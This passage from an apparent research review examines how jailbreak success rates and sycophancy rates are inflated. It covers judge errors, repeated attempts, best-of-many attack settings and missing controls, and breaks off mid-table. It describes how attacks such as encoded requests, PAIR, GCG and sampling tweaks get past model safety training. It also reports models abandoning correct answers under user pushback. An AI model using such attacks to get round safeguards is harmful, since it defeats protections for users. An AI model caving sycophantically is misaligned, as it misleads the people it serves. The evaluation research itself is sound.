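The keyword rule overstated the average score by almost half the scale and tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Some of the bias arises because a yes-or-no judge has to score a half-useful answer as 0 or 1. But that can't be the main reason, because the rule's average error was smaller on responses that the raters gave some credit (0.37) than on all responses (0.58). The error must have been largest on the responses they considered completely harmless.

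Two experiments help explain why so many responses were neither refusals nor useful. In the first, Souly and colleagues applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests even without an attack, so a lower score had to reflect lower ability rather than reluctance. The attacks that made ordinary models most willing to answer tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. In the second, the same kinds of attack tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on 171 harmless multiple-choice questions. A request in an unusual encoding, for example, may get past a model's safety training but also be harder for the model to answer well. A judge that checks only for refusals would count that attack as a success however poor the answer was.

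On GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 37 attacks scored well below their published success rates. The two measures aren't quite comparable, because a StrongREJECT average of 0.4 could mean that 40% of the answers were perfect or that all of them were mediocre. The models still looked vulnerable under the stricter judge. When Souly and colleagues took the best attack for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three models.

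### How accurate are newer judges?

In September 2026 Mu compared six jailbreak judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from four older models (Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4) under five attacks. Three people labelled each response, with good agreement (Krippendorff's α = 0.823, where 1 is perfect). JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, of which 73 are real successes. It leaves out explicit refusals, so the cases are harder. To compare the methods rather than the models behind them, Mu ran all the judges on the same language model except HarmBench's classifier, which doesn't need one.

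JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate method. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT's rubric was second, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of JailMeter-Eva.

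The published scores for JailMeter-Eva are enough to reconstruct each judge's errors. The last three columns below apply those error rates to different true success rates. The middle rate, 22%, is the true rate in the dataset.

| Judge | False positives | Misses | Reported if true rate is 5% | If 22% | If 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 10 of 257 (3.9%) | 6 of 73 | 8.3% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
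| StrongREJECT | 15 of 257 (5.8%) | 8 of 73 | 10.0% | 24.2% | 55.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 30 of 257 (11.7%) | 18 of 73 | 14.9% | 25.8% | 49.9% |

At the dataset's own rate, even JailbreakBench overstates success by less than 4 points, because its misses offset most of its false positives. If the true rate were 5%, it would report almost three times that rate. Judge error is therefore a serious problem for claims that an attack occasionally defeats a well-defended model, but a much smaller one for claims that an attack works about a quarter of the time.

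These error rates may not hold for newer models or for languages other than English. The same team created the JADES judge and JailbreakQR, so JailbreakQR could favour JADES, but JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, a set from the team behind a competing judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reached a much bleaker conclusion in March 2026. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B, under five attacks. Judges, including LlamaGuard and HarmBench's classifier, performed on average only slightly better than chance. But the human raters saw a response only if a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged it as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, and left the cases judges are most likely to get wrong. The result is therefore compatible with Mu's, and it doesn't measure a judge's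 accuracy over everything a model writes.

The audit is still evidence of inflation, because a success rate counts flagged responses. The audit corrects each reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. In the earlier example, precision is about 32%, so the reported 14% becomes 4.5%. This is slightly below the true 5%, because the method removes false positives but doesn't restore missed successes.

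### When errors differ between models or attacks

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers defeat equally often, 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both. On one system, it counts 90% of successful attacks as successes but also counts 30% of failed attacks as successes, so the expected measured success rate is 60%. On the other, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the expected measured rate is 46%, a 14-point difference due entirely to the judge's errors.

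The choice of judge can also change which real model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues for one attack on two Anthropic models. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, reversing the order. The same team noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual safe responses for compliance, an error that was rare with other models.

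Beyer and colleagues made a much larger comparison, running HarmBench's classifier and a StrongREJECT judge on about 5.27 million responses. The two differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. At least one judge must be inaccurate where the gaps are that large, though the comparison doesn't show which. Attacks that append strings of nonsense characters may provoke incoherent replies that a judge misclassifies as compliance. That would inflate the attack's effect over the baseline as well as its success rate.

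Correcting the rates for a judge's errors can make matters worse if researchers estimate those errors on one model and apply them to another. Fiedler showed this with judges that marked answers to academic questions. In biology, the gap between TPR and FPR for one judge was 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A shared correction produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. The same arithmetic applies to jailbreak rates. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence, which should catch large differences of this kind, though not small ones.

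### Harmless requests in harmful test sets

Even a judge that detects compliance perfectly will inflate the attack success rate (ASR) if some of the test requests are harmless. Suppose 30% of the requests are harmless and the model always answers them, while it answers 5% of the harmful ones. The measured ASR is 30% + 0.7 × 5% = 33.5%. If an attack raises compliance on the harmful requests to 60%, the measured ASR rises to 72%, so the attack appears to add 38.5 percentage points instead of 55. Harmless requests therefore act like false positives, but comparing the judge with human raters won't reveal them if the raters also look only for compliance.

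Harmless requests are probably a major reason for the high baselines in Chu and colleagues' evaluation, which reached 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. Chu and colleagues also reported that attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests behind that figure a clear violation if answered.

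Most of the other nine fail for a similar reason. They ask whether the model can do something forbidden but leave out the details it would need. One asks for scripts for phoning constituents, and the sample answer from Llama 3 is a bland template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. Another asks for campaign materials but never mentions politics, and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request. Llama 3 refused the request that clearly broke the rules.

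Other test sets have the same weakness. Souly and colleagues found that MaliciousInstruct includes a request about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places, and that GPT-4 readily discussed them. When they built StrongREJECT, they dropped the older sets' categories on politics and lobbying because models almost always answered those requests without an attack. They also removed individual requests that models didn't refuse. This filtering keeps out harmless items but also excludes harmful requests that models already answer. The resulting rate therefore measures how well an attack overcomes refusals, not how often a model complies with harmful requests.

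### What strict judges miss

Some judges make attacks look weaker than they are. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a comparison by Mei and colleagues in which a keyword rule gave one persuasion-based attack a success rate of 0% on every model, while another judge gave up to 43%. In the StrongREJECT study, OpenAI's moderation filter almost never rated harmless responses as harmful, but it badly underrated harmful ones. The problem is smaller in Mu's figures, where JailbreakBench missed about a quarter of the real successes and JADES missed one in twelve.

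Misses are harder to detect than false positives. A researcher can find false positives by reading the responses that the judge flagged, but has to search the rejected ones for misses. If an attack works 5% of the time, a random sample of 100 responses will contain only about five real successes, far too few to estimate the judge's true positive rate. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the raters saw only responses that a judge had already flagged. The paper can therefore show which of those harmful responses the judges it tested missed, but not what the flagging judge missed. Checking only the responses a judge flagged can show where it overstates success but not where it understates it, so the literature probably makes judges' errors look more one-sided than they are.

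A lenient definition of success can also be justified. A developer checking whether safety training held has reason to count every willing answer as a failure, even a useless one, because a more capable model might give a useful answer to the same prompt. The StrongREJECT experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the loss of ability they measured may be smaller in stronger models. Usefulness is the better standard for estimating how much an attack would help a criminal today. A keyword rule measures both willingness and usefulness poorly, because it counts gibberish as a willing answer.

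## How far do repeated attempts and hand-picked settings raise a jailbreak rate?

Even with an accurate judge, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many responses researchers collect for each request and how they combine the verdicts. Many researchers count a request as broken if any response succeeds, so collecting more responses raises the ASR. Researchers can also run an attack under many settings and report the best result.

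### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

probability of success within K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 10% within ten attempts, 60% within 90 and 98% within 392.

This formula applies to one request at a time. It can't convert the average ASR of a test set into a rate for many attempts, because some requests are harder than others. The table shows three invented sets of 100 requests, and each set has an average single-attempt ASR of 1%.

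| How the 1% average arises | One attempt | Within 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 98% |
| Ten requests succeed 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 10% |
| One request always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, repeated attempts raise the jailbreak rate most when all requests are equally hard. Applying the formula to an average therefore gives an upper limit, which may be far above the actual rate.

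Real requests differ widely in how likely each attempt is to succeed. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues analysed repeated attacks using 159 HarmBench requests on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. On most of the models, however, the average success rate across requests approached 100% much more slowly, because a minority of requests had tiny success probabilities and kept failing for thousands of attempts. On Llama 3 8B, every request succeeded within the attempt budget, and the average rose faster.

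Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this inequality with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the model gives

ASR within N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. A small α means that many requests have a success probability near zero, so the rate climbs slowly. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of their simulations, the average single-attempt rate is 9%. The exact version of the model then gives 41% within 10 attempts, 74% within 100 and 89% within 1,000. The simple formula, wrongly applied to the 9% average, would give 61% within 10 and practically 100% within 100. When Feng and colleagues used 100 real attempts per request to predict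 the rate at 1,000, their average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a naive forecast.

Forecasts of this kind depend on the hardest requests, and a small test set contains few of them. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the success curves for random subsets of a larger set followed the general curve only up to a point. Beyond it, the single hardest request in each subset determined the curve. The far end of a success curve from 50 or 100 requests may therefore depend on just one request.

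Researchers who keep all their responses can report success rates for fewer attempts without new runs. If H of G responses to a request succeeded, the chance that N of them, drawn at random, include at least one success is 1 − C(G − H, N) / C(G, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A request with 2 successes in 100 responses therefore has a 19% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

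### One response against 392

Huang and colleagues (2023) made the comparison that gave one method 392 responses and the other only one. Their attack, Generation Exploitation, sends harmful requests unchanged and varies only the sampling settings, such as temperature. They reported an attack success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to the request.

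Chouldechova and colleagues reconstructed how each figure was produced. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and a classifier judged that one. GCG refined its string over 500 steps for each request, but the model then produced only one response to the final version. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would almost always count as a success for Generation Exploitation and almost never for GCG. The 58-point gap therefore reflects differences in both method and counting, which can't be separated using the published figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful on a request if any of 392 of its intermediate strings works.

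Even with equal numbers of responses, the two attacks wouldn't take equal effort, because GCG's refinement also takes computing time. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu et al., 2024) timed both attacks on five open models. GCG took 2,162 minutes on average, and Generation Exploitation with 50 responses per request took 341. If the time grows in proportion to the number of responses, 392 responses would take about 2,700 minutes. These rough timings come from a different experiment, but they suggest that the two methods may have used similar amounts of computing. Huang and colleagues might then have had a reasonable case for comparing success per hour, but their two percentages don't measure that.

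Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether the sampling settings themselves make a model more vulnerable. They reused the 100 requests on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, drew 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings, and added two higher temperatures. On the 13B model, the single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the output more random.

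Both can happen because different patterns can produce the same 20% average. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, making 49 attempts at each jailbreaks only those 20, but if all 100 succeed a fifth of the time, 49 attempts jailbreak nearly all of them. Raising the temperature moved the model from something like the first pattern towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but more requests had at least a small chance. This partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that certain settings make models more vulnerable. On the 7B model, the single-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature, so some of the effect there was real.

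### Plain requests as a baseline

Repetition alone can raise the ASR substantially, so an attack that gets 50 attempts should be compared with a baseline that also gets 50. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, compared with 31% when each request was sent once without a jailbreak. The jailbreak's effect is 57 percentage points relative to the single-attempt baseline but only 5 relative to the 50-attempt baseline.

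Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable, because they used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, who had GPT-4 check each response against three criteria. The 83% relies on the classifier from Huang and colleagues' study. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the two judges to mostly agree.

A later experiment gives more reason to doubt that classifier. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% by a keyword rule, 80% by the same classifier, 50% by a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions, and about 42% by an informal reading of the responses. Some responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request, and a temperature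 of 2.0 would probably produce more of them.

False positives also accumulate over attempts, following the same formula as real successes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts, even if the model never complied. The 83% may therefore be much too high.

Chu and colleagues' results allow a comparison that uses a single judge, because one of their 17 attacks, Generation Exploitation, uses plain requests. They ran it under 50 settings, with one response per setting. The table shows their results for the five open models, all small and released in 2023 or 2024.

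| Model | Plain request, once | Plain request, 50 responses | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 52% | 95% | 100% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 38% | 80% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 72% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 50% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 44% | 55% |

On Llama 2, sampling 50 responses to the plain request gave a higher success rate than every jailbreak except the best one. Repetition accounts for 41 points of the best jailbreak's 57-point lead over a single request. On Llama 3 it accounts for only 11 of 49 points, so the best jailbreak clearly had an effect beyond that of repetition. The suspicion that elaborate jailbreaks barely improve on repeating the request is well founded for some models from 2023, but not for all five.

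### Requiring success every time

The most generous way to score K jailbreak attempts is to count any success, and the strictest is to require all K to succeed. Over ten attempts, a request that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of counting as a jailbreak under the first rule and a 0.1% chance under the second.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four automated attacks on five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with two versions of the classifier Llama Guard as judges. When they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of a single one, the attack success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. They concluded that single verdicts overstate success by that amount. For an attack called PAIR, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

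But the fall doesn't show that the original rates were too high. With the judge's temperature at zero, requiring ten successful verdicts changed nothing, so the whole fall came from randomness in the judge. A random judge can reject real successes as well as accept failures, so the strict rule removes some real successes along with the false ones. If a judge recognises a real success 95% of the time, only about 60% of real successes will get ten correct verdicts in a row. The test set also had only ten requests. The experiment is good evidence for running judges at temperature zero, but the strict rate measures something different from the ordinary rate and can't be used to correct it.

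The models under attack can also be inconsistent, even at temperature zero. Monteuuis and colleagues asked two commercial models 20 harmless questions ten times each at that setting. The exact-match rate between answers was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeating an identical prompt can therefore produce a different answer, though not necessarily a different decision about whether to comply.

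### The best of 36 settings

Many attacks have adjustable parts, and authors often report only the combination that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to publish alongside it:

Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

Union Coverage = share of requests that at least one setting breaks

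A Variant Sensitivity Measure of 0 means that all settings work equally well, and a value near 1 means that the best one is far above the average. Both measures were calculated for two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. The first attack, which disguises the request with a letter code, had 36 settings. The second was PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request over several rounds. Its nine settings combined three templates with three choices for the number of rounds.

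| Attack and model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter code, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Letter code, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Letter code, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |

On Mistral 7B, the best version of the letter code scored five times the mean, and each request succeeded with at least one version.

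Some of the gap between best and mean would appear even if the settings made no difference. Suppose all 36 settings have a true success rate of 20% on every request. If a researcher tests each setting on 100 requests, the standard error is 4 points, and the best of the 36 scores will average a little over 28%. The winner's curse alone would then produce a Variant Sensitivity Measure of about 0.3. Noise can't explain the results for the letter code on Mistral, where scores ranged from 0% to 81%, but it would matter when scores are closer together.

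Union Coverage rises even more with repetition. In the same example, each request gets 36 chances of 20%, so more than 99.9% of requests would be jailbroken at least once. Chance alone can therefore produce a high union, which Maple and colleagues interpret as a sign that settings complement each other by succeeding on different requests. Their PAIR results don't suggest anything more than chance. On Mistral, after three rounds, the three templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 88%. Three independent attempts with those rates would reach 93% (1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31). In all six combinations of model and number of rounds, the observed union was between 1 and 5 points below the figure for independent attempts. It should have been above that figure if each template worked best on different requests. Running one template three times might have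 achieved nearly as much, but Maple and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

### Is the mean a fair yardstick?

The mean ASR depends on which settings the researcher puts in the grid. One of the letter code's two adjustable parts is the number of the 26 letters that stay unchanged, and the grid used 0, 5, 10, 13, 18 and 26. At 26, the whole request stays readable, and this value gave the best result on all three models. On Mistral, the six versions with a readable request averaged 66%, and the 30 with at least some disguise averaged 6%.

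The headline 81% is therefore the rate for an attack with its disguise switched off. Without a plain-request baseline for Mistral, we can't tell how much the rest of the attack contributed. The low scores elsewhere may also be weak evidence of safety, since models this small may have been unable to read the code. The mean also depends heavily on which values the grid includes. Leaving out the three lowest would have raised it from 15.9% to 28.1% and lowered the Variant Sensitivity Measure from 0.80 to 0.65, without changing the best result.

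PAIR has a similar problem, because its grid includes runs that stopped after one or two rounds. Counting only the three-round runs on Mistral gives a mean jailbreak rate of 59% and lowers the Variant Sensitivity Measure from 0.425 to 0.145, so most of the apparent sensitivity there came from including the shorter runs.

A mean over settings describes typical performance only if the tested settings resemble those that real attackers choose, and attackers have no reason to choose at random. Maple and colleagues ask authors to state the distribution of settings behind the mean, so that readers can judge whether it is reasonable. To measure how well a tuned attack works, a researcher can pick the best setting on one set of requests and report its ASR on another. The second ASR still reflects any real advantage of that setting, but isn't inflated by the luck that helped it score best on the first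 set.

Chouldechova and colleagues list this held-out rate separately from the best rate on the original requests, but published papers often don't make such distinctions clear. In Chu and colleagues' evaluation, "Top-1" counts a request as a success if any attempt at it succeeds. The paper that introduced another attack, GPTFuzzer, uses the same term for the success rate of the single best template over all requests. For the same set of responses, Chu and colleagues' measure can give a much higher rate.

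### What an attacker's persistence justifies

Security researchers have good reason to count a jailbreak as successful if any of many attempts works. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer needs to get it only once, and a program can send thousands of requests in parallel. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that the success rate over many attempts measures the risk more accurately than the single-attempt rate.

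Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows that a developer who tests each request only once can publish a correct success rate that gives false reassurance. When they sent each of the 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B once, none succeeded according to any of their three judges. After 100 responses each, about 42% had succeeded by the informal reading. If all the requests were equally hard, a chance of roughly 0.5% per response would produce that result, and a test with one response per request would find no successes about three times out of four.

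The same argument applies to settings. An attacker can read the literature and start with the best one, so an average that includes 30 bad ones is irrelevant. Maple and colleagues accept the best attack success rate as a valid summary of the strongest setting, but they object that it can understate exposure, because an attacker can switch settings whenever a request fails. On Mistral, that attacker would succeed on 100% of the requests, compared with 81% using only the best setting.

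If the claim is that an attacker with a given budget of attempts could break a certain share of requests, it is right to count a request as broken when any attempt succeeds, and a single-attempt rate understates the exposure. The claim needs to state the budget, because with unlimited attempts the rate approaches the share of requests with a nonzero chance of success, which shows only that those requests can be broken.

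A jailbreak rate based on repeated attempts also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. In the experiments, a judge searches hundreds of responses for one that complies, but a real attacker has to do the searching. This is easy for a threatening letter but much harder for technical instructions, and someone who can pick out the correct ones may not need the model's help. The attacker must also be able to retry. Generation Exploitation requires control over the sampling settings, which people running an open model have but users of a commercial service may not. The provider of a commercial service can also watch for hundreds of near-identical forbidden requests.

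An attacker's persistence doesn't justify ranking methods on unequal budgets. An attacker who can collect 392 responses with one method can spend comparable effort on another, and the ranking may depend on the budget. Feng and colleagues found that two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini had switched order by the fifteenth attempt. Persistence also doesn't justify including the part of a best score that is due to luck. In the example with 36 equally good settings, an attacker who adopted the setting that scored 28% would succeed on 20% of new attempts. Judge errors don't help the attacker either, no matter how many accumulate over repeated attempts.

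To estimate typical risk, such as how often its chatbot will give a patient dangerous advice, a hospital needs the single-attempt rate, measured under the settings it uses and on the questions its patients ask. If a question has a 1% chance of getting a dangerous answer, it will almost certainly count as a failure in a test that allows 392 attempts, but about 99 out of 100 patients who ask it once will get a safe reply.

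## Are sycophancy rates inflated?

Sycophancy research mostly concerns ordinary users rather than determined attackers, so the relevant figure is how often a model gives in to users in typical use, compared with how it would have answered without pressure. Many published rates lack that comparison, although adding it lowers some of them much less than one might expect.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

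Some of the earliest sycophancy tests include the user's opinion in the prompt. In 2023 Perez and colleagues put before each question an invented biography of a user with a certain political or philosophical view, and measured how far the model's answers moved towards that view.

Other tests let the model answer first and then challenge it. *Are You Sure?* (2023) introduced the FlipFlop experiment, in which a simulated user asks a classification question, challenges the answer with a reply such as "Are you sure?", and then requests a final answer. The challenge offers no evidence and suggests no other answer. In a stronger version, the user names a wrong answer for the model to adopt.

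Some studies test how models respond when a user keeps objecting. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) built SYCON-Bench, which records how soon a model gives in and how often it changes its position over five turns. *SPINE* (2026) uses conversations of up to 25 turns and bases each new challenge on the model's last reply.

Questions about personal conduct usually have no answer key, so *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models and humans affirm what a user has done or plans to do.

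### The missing control

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly on 80% of attempts. It gets about 80 right the first time. If it answered all 100 afresh, about 16 of those 80 would be wrong and about 16 of the other 20 would be right, so its accuracy would stay about the same. But a researcher who challenges only the 80 correct answers will see about 20% of them turn wrong, even if the challenge has no effect.

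The remedy is to subtract the baseline, as for any other effect:

net flip rate = flip rate after the challenge − flip rate after a neutral request to answer again

The 20% in the example assumes that each new answer is independent of the old one. In most challenge tests, however, the model can see its first answer and tends to repeat it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this tendency in October 2026 on eleven commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They replayed conversations consisting of a question, an answer and one line of pushback, and compared each with the same conversation without the pushback. The questions were 240 short moral stories and a set of arithmetic problems that require tracking two counters over many rounds.

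On the longest arithmetic problems tested, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers without pushback. If they had answered again independently, 27% to 41% of the new answers would have differed from the old ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of change without pushback reached 26%. If a challenge turned 35% of correct answers wrong, subtracting a 1% rate without pushback would leave a net flip rate of 34 points, while subtracting 26% would leave 9.

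The right control for a challenge is therefore the same conversation without the challenge. Subtracting the rate for fresh answers would usually overcorrect. When the user's opinion comes with the question, the control is the question without the opinion. *PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) uses this kind of control, comparing a neutral version of each question with one that asserts a false answer.

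Huang and Zhang compared their design with 14 earlier ones. None had a control that kept the conversation and deleted only the pushback, though about half had a partial version. FlipFlop had no such control. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that FlipFlop's challenge flipped 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks, but we can't tell how many would have changed anyway. Rates could be inflated in every study that lacks the control, but Huang and Zhang's clearest case of a large correction is one model on one task.

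Even with a matched control, some of the measured changes have little to do with deference. Huang and Zhang put an answer in the conversation that the model rarely gave on its own. Almost any pushback then moved nine of ten models back towards their usual answer, by 33 to 77 points more than the control did. In such flips, the pushback mostly prompts the model to return to the answer it usually gives.

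### Corrections counted as sycophancy

A model that changes its answer after a challenge may be correcting a mistake. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a challenge turns 8 right answers wrong and 16 wrong answers right. The flip rate is 24%, yet accuracy has risen from 80% to 88%. Where an answer key exists, a researcher can calculate two net rates instead of one:

net loss = P(wrong after challenge | right at first) − P(wrong after neutral repeat | right at first)

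net correction = P(right after challenge | wrong at first) − P(right after neutral repeat | wrong at first)

When the user names the opposite answer, a model that simply obeys will change right answers to wrong and wrong answers to right at similar rates, while a model that checks its work will correct more answers than it gets newly wrong.

Huang and Zhang found both patterns in the arithmetic test. When the user expressed a fairly confident opposing view, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Pushback mostly prompted this model to check its arithmetic. Visible calculations appeared in 15% of its replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under most of the civil challenges, where at least 84% of the replies with calculations ended on the correct side.

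Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched answers without showing any new work. When presented with an opposing view, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. A bare "Are you sure?" had the opposite effect, favouring corrections by 17.5 points. A single flip rate would overstate how sycophantic Sonnet is, because it does not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulations.

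### Two confounds in SycEval

SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, separates the two directions but calls both of them sycophancy. Its headline comparison is between objections the user makes before the model answers and objections made afterwards. On mathematics questions, the sycophancy rates were 61.75% and 56.52% respectively. Fanous and colleagues attributed the 5.23-point gap to the timing of the objection. They found no significant difference on medical questions.

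In September 2026 Gupta and colleagues showed that SycEval's early and late objections differ in content as well as timing. An objection made before the model answers has to name an alternative, because there is no answer yet to dispute. The late objection names no alternative at the two weakest of its four levels, where the user only doubts the answer or also claims expertise. At the two strongest levels, which add a justification or a false citation, both the early and late objections name an answer.

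Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, in which an objection follows the model's answer and names an alternative. They tested three small open models, drawing 20 responses to each item at a temperature of 0.7. The multiple-choice items came from four standard question sets, and the two Qwen models each answered 42 items they had initially got right and 40 they had got wrong. The free-form tests used SycEval's own mathematics and medical questions, and a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the objections and judged the responses. The outcome was the follow rate, the share of responses that match the answer the user asserts, whether or not that answer is correct. The table shows changes in percentage points.

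| Model and format | Naming an answer, same timing | Objecting earlier, answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The timing effect reversed in three of the five tests when naming was held constant. Llama's free-form results support the explanation particularly well. Naming an answer raised the follow rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points for the two weakest objections, but by only a few points for the two strongest, where SycEval's wording already named one.

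However, much of the naming effect consists of corrections. On the multiple-choice items, naming an answer raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B abandoned right answers from 18.5% to 43.5%, but it also raised the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers from 12.1% to 77.8%. For Qwen3-4B, the rate of abandoning right answers fell from 2.0% to 1.0%, while the rate of correcting wrong ones rose from 13.8% to 42.4%. This isn't surprising, because a model told only that it is wrong still has to find the right option, and naming that option removes that step.

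The other confound is the position of the formatting instruction. Automatically graded benchmarks include an instruction on how to reply, for example with a single letter, and SycEval puts it in the objection. Gupta and colleagues compared this placement with putting the instruction in the original question, using 36 multiple-choice items that both Qwen models had answered correctly. Moving the instruction to the question raised caving by 19.0 points on Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points on Qwen3-4B. The difference between the models was significant (p = 0.0059), but the evidence for each shift alone is weaker. The shift on Qwen3-4B was not significant, and the shift on Qwen2.5-3B was 14.3 points when all 42 items it had answered correctly were included. The two instructions also differed slightly in wording.

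The free-form test avoided that last problem by moving SycEval's exact sentence. The caving rate fell by 5.1 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and stayed almost the same on Qwen3-4B. Almost all of Llama's change came from right answers, which it gave up 42.8% of the time, down from 54.7%. The format can also raise the rate directly. In the multiple-choice test, Llama caved 80.1% of the time when the objection included an instruction to answer with a single letter, and 59.5% when it included no instruction. The higher figure overstates how often Llama caves to a user who gives no such instruction by about 20 points.

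The naming confound undermines SycEval's explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show that either published rate is too high. If the later objections had all named an answer, their rate would probably have been higher. Gupta and colleagues didn't test the commercial models behind the published figures, and they don't claim to know how much of the 5.23-point gap is due to naming.

### Tag questions and the choice of neutral wording

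A control can also mislead, because there is usually more than one neutral way to ask a question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models released over about four years on tag questions, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" The 20 items were personal decisions between two defensible options, from naming a cat to accepting a job. Parikh asked about both options in each decision, so that a model's preference for one would cancel out, and took four yes-or-no replies per question.

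Each item appeared in three wordings. One asked about a single option, another listed both options first, and the last asked whether the user should go with the option. For each wording, Parikh compared a neutral question with versions that added a confident tag ("right?") or a tentative one ("maybe?").

| Neutral question | Agreement when neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" | Models that agreed significantly less / more with "right?" than when neutral |
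|---|---|---|---|---|
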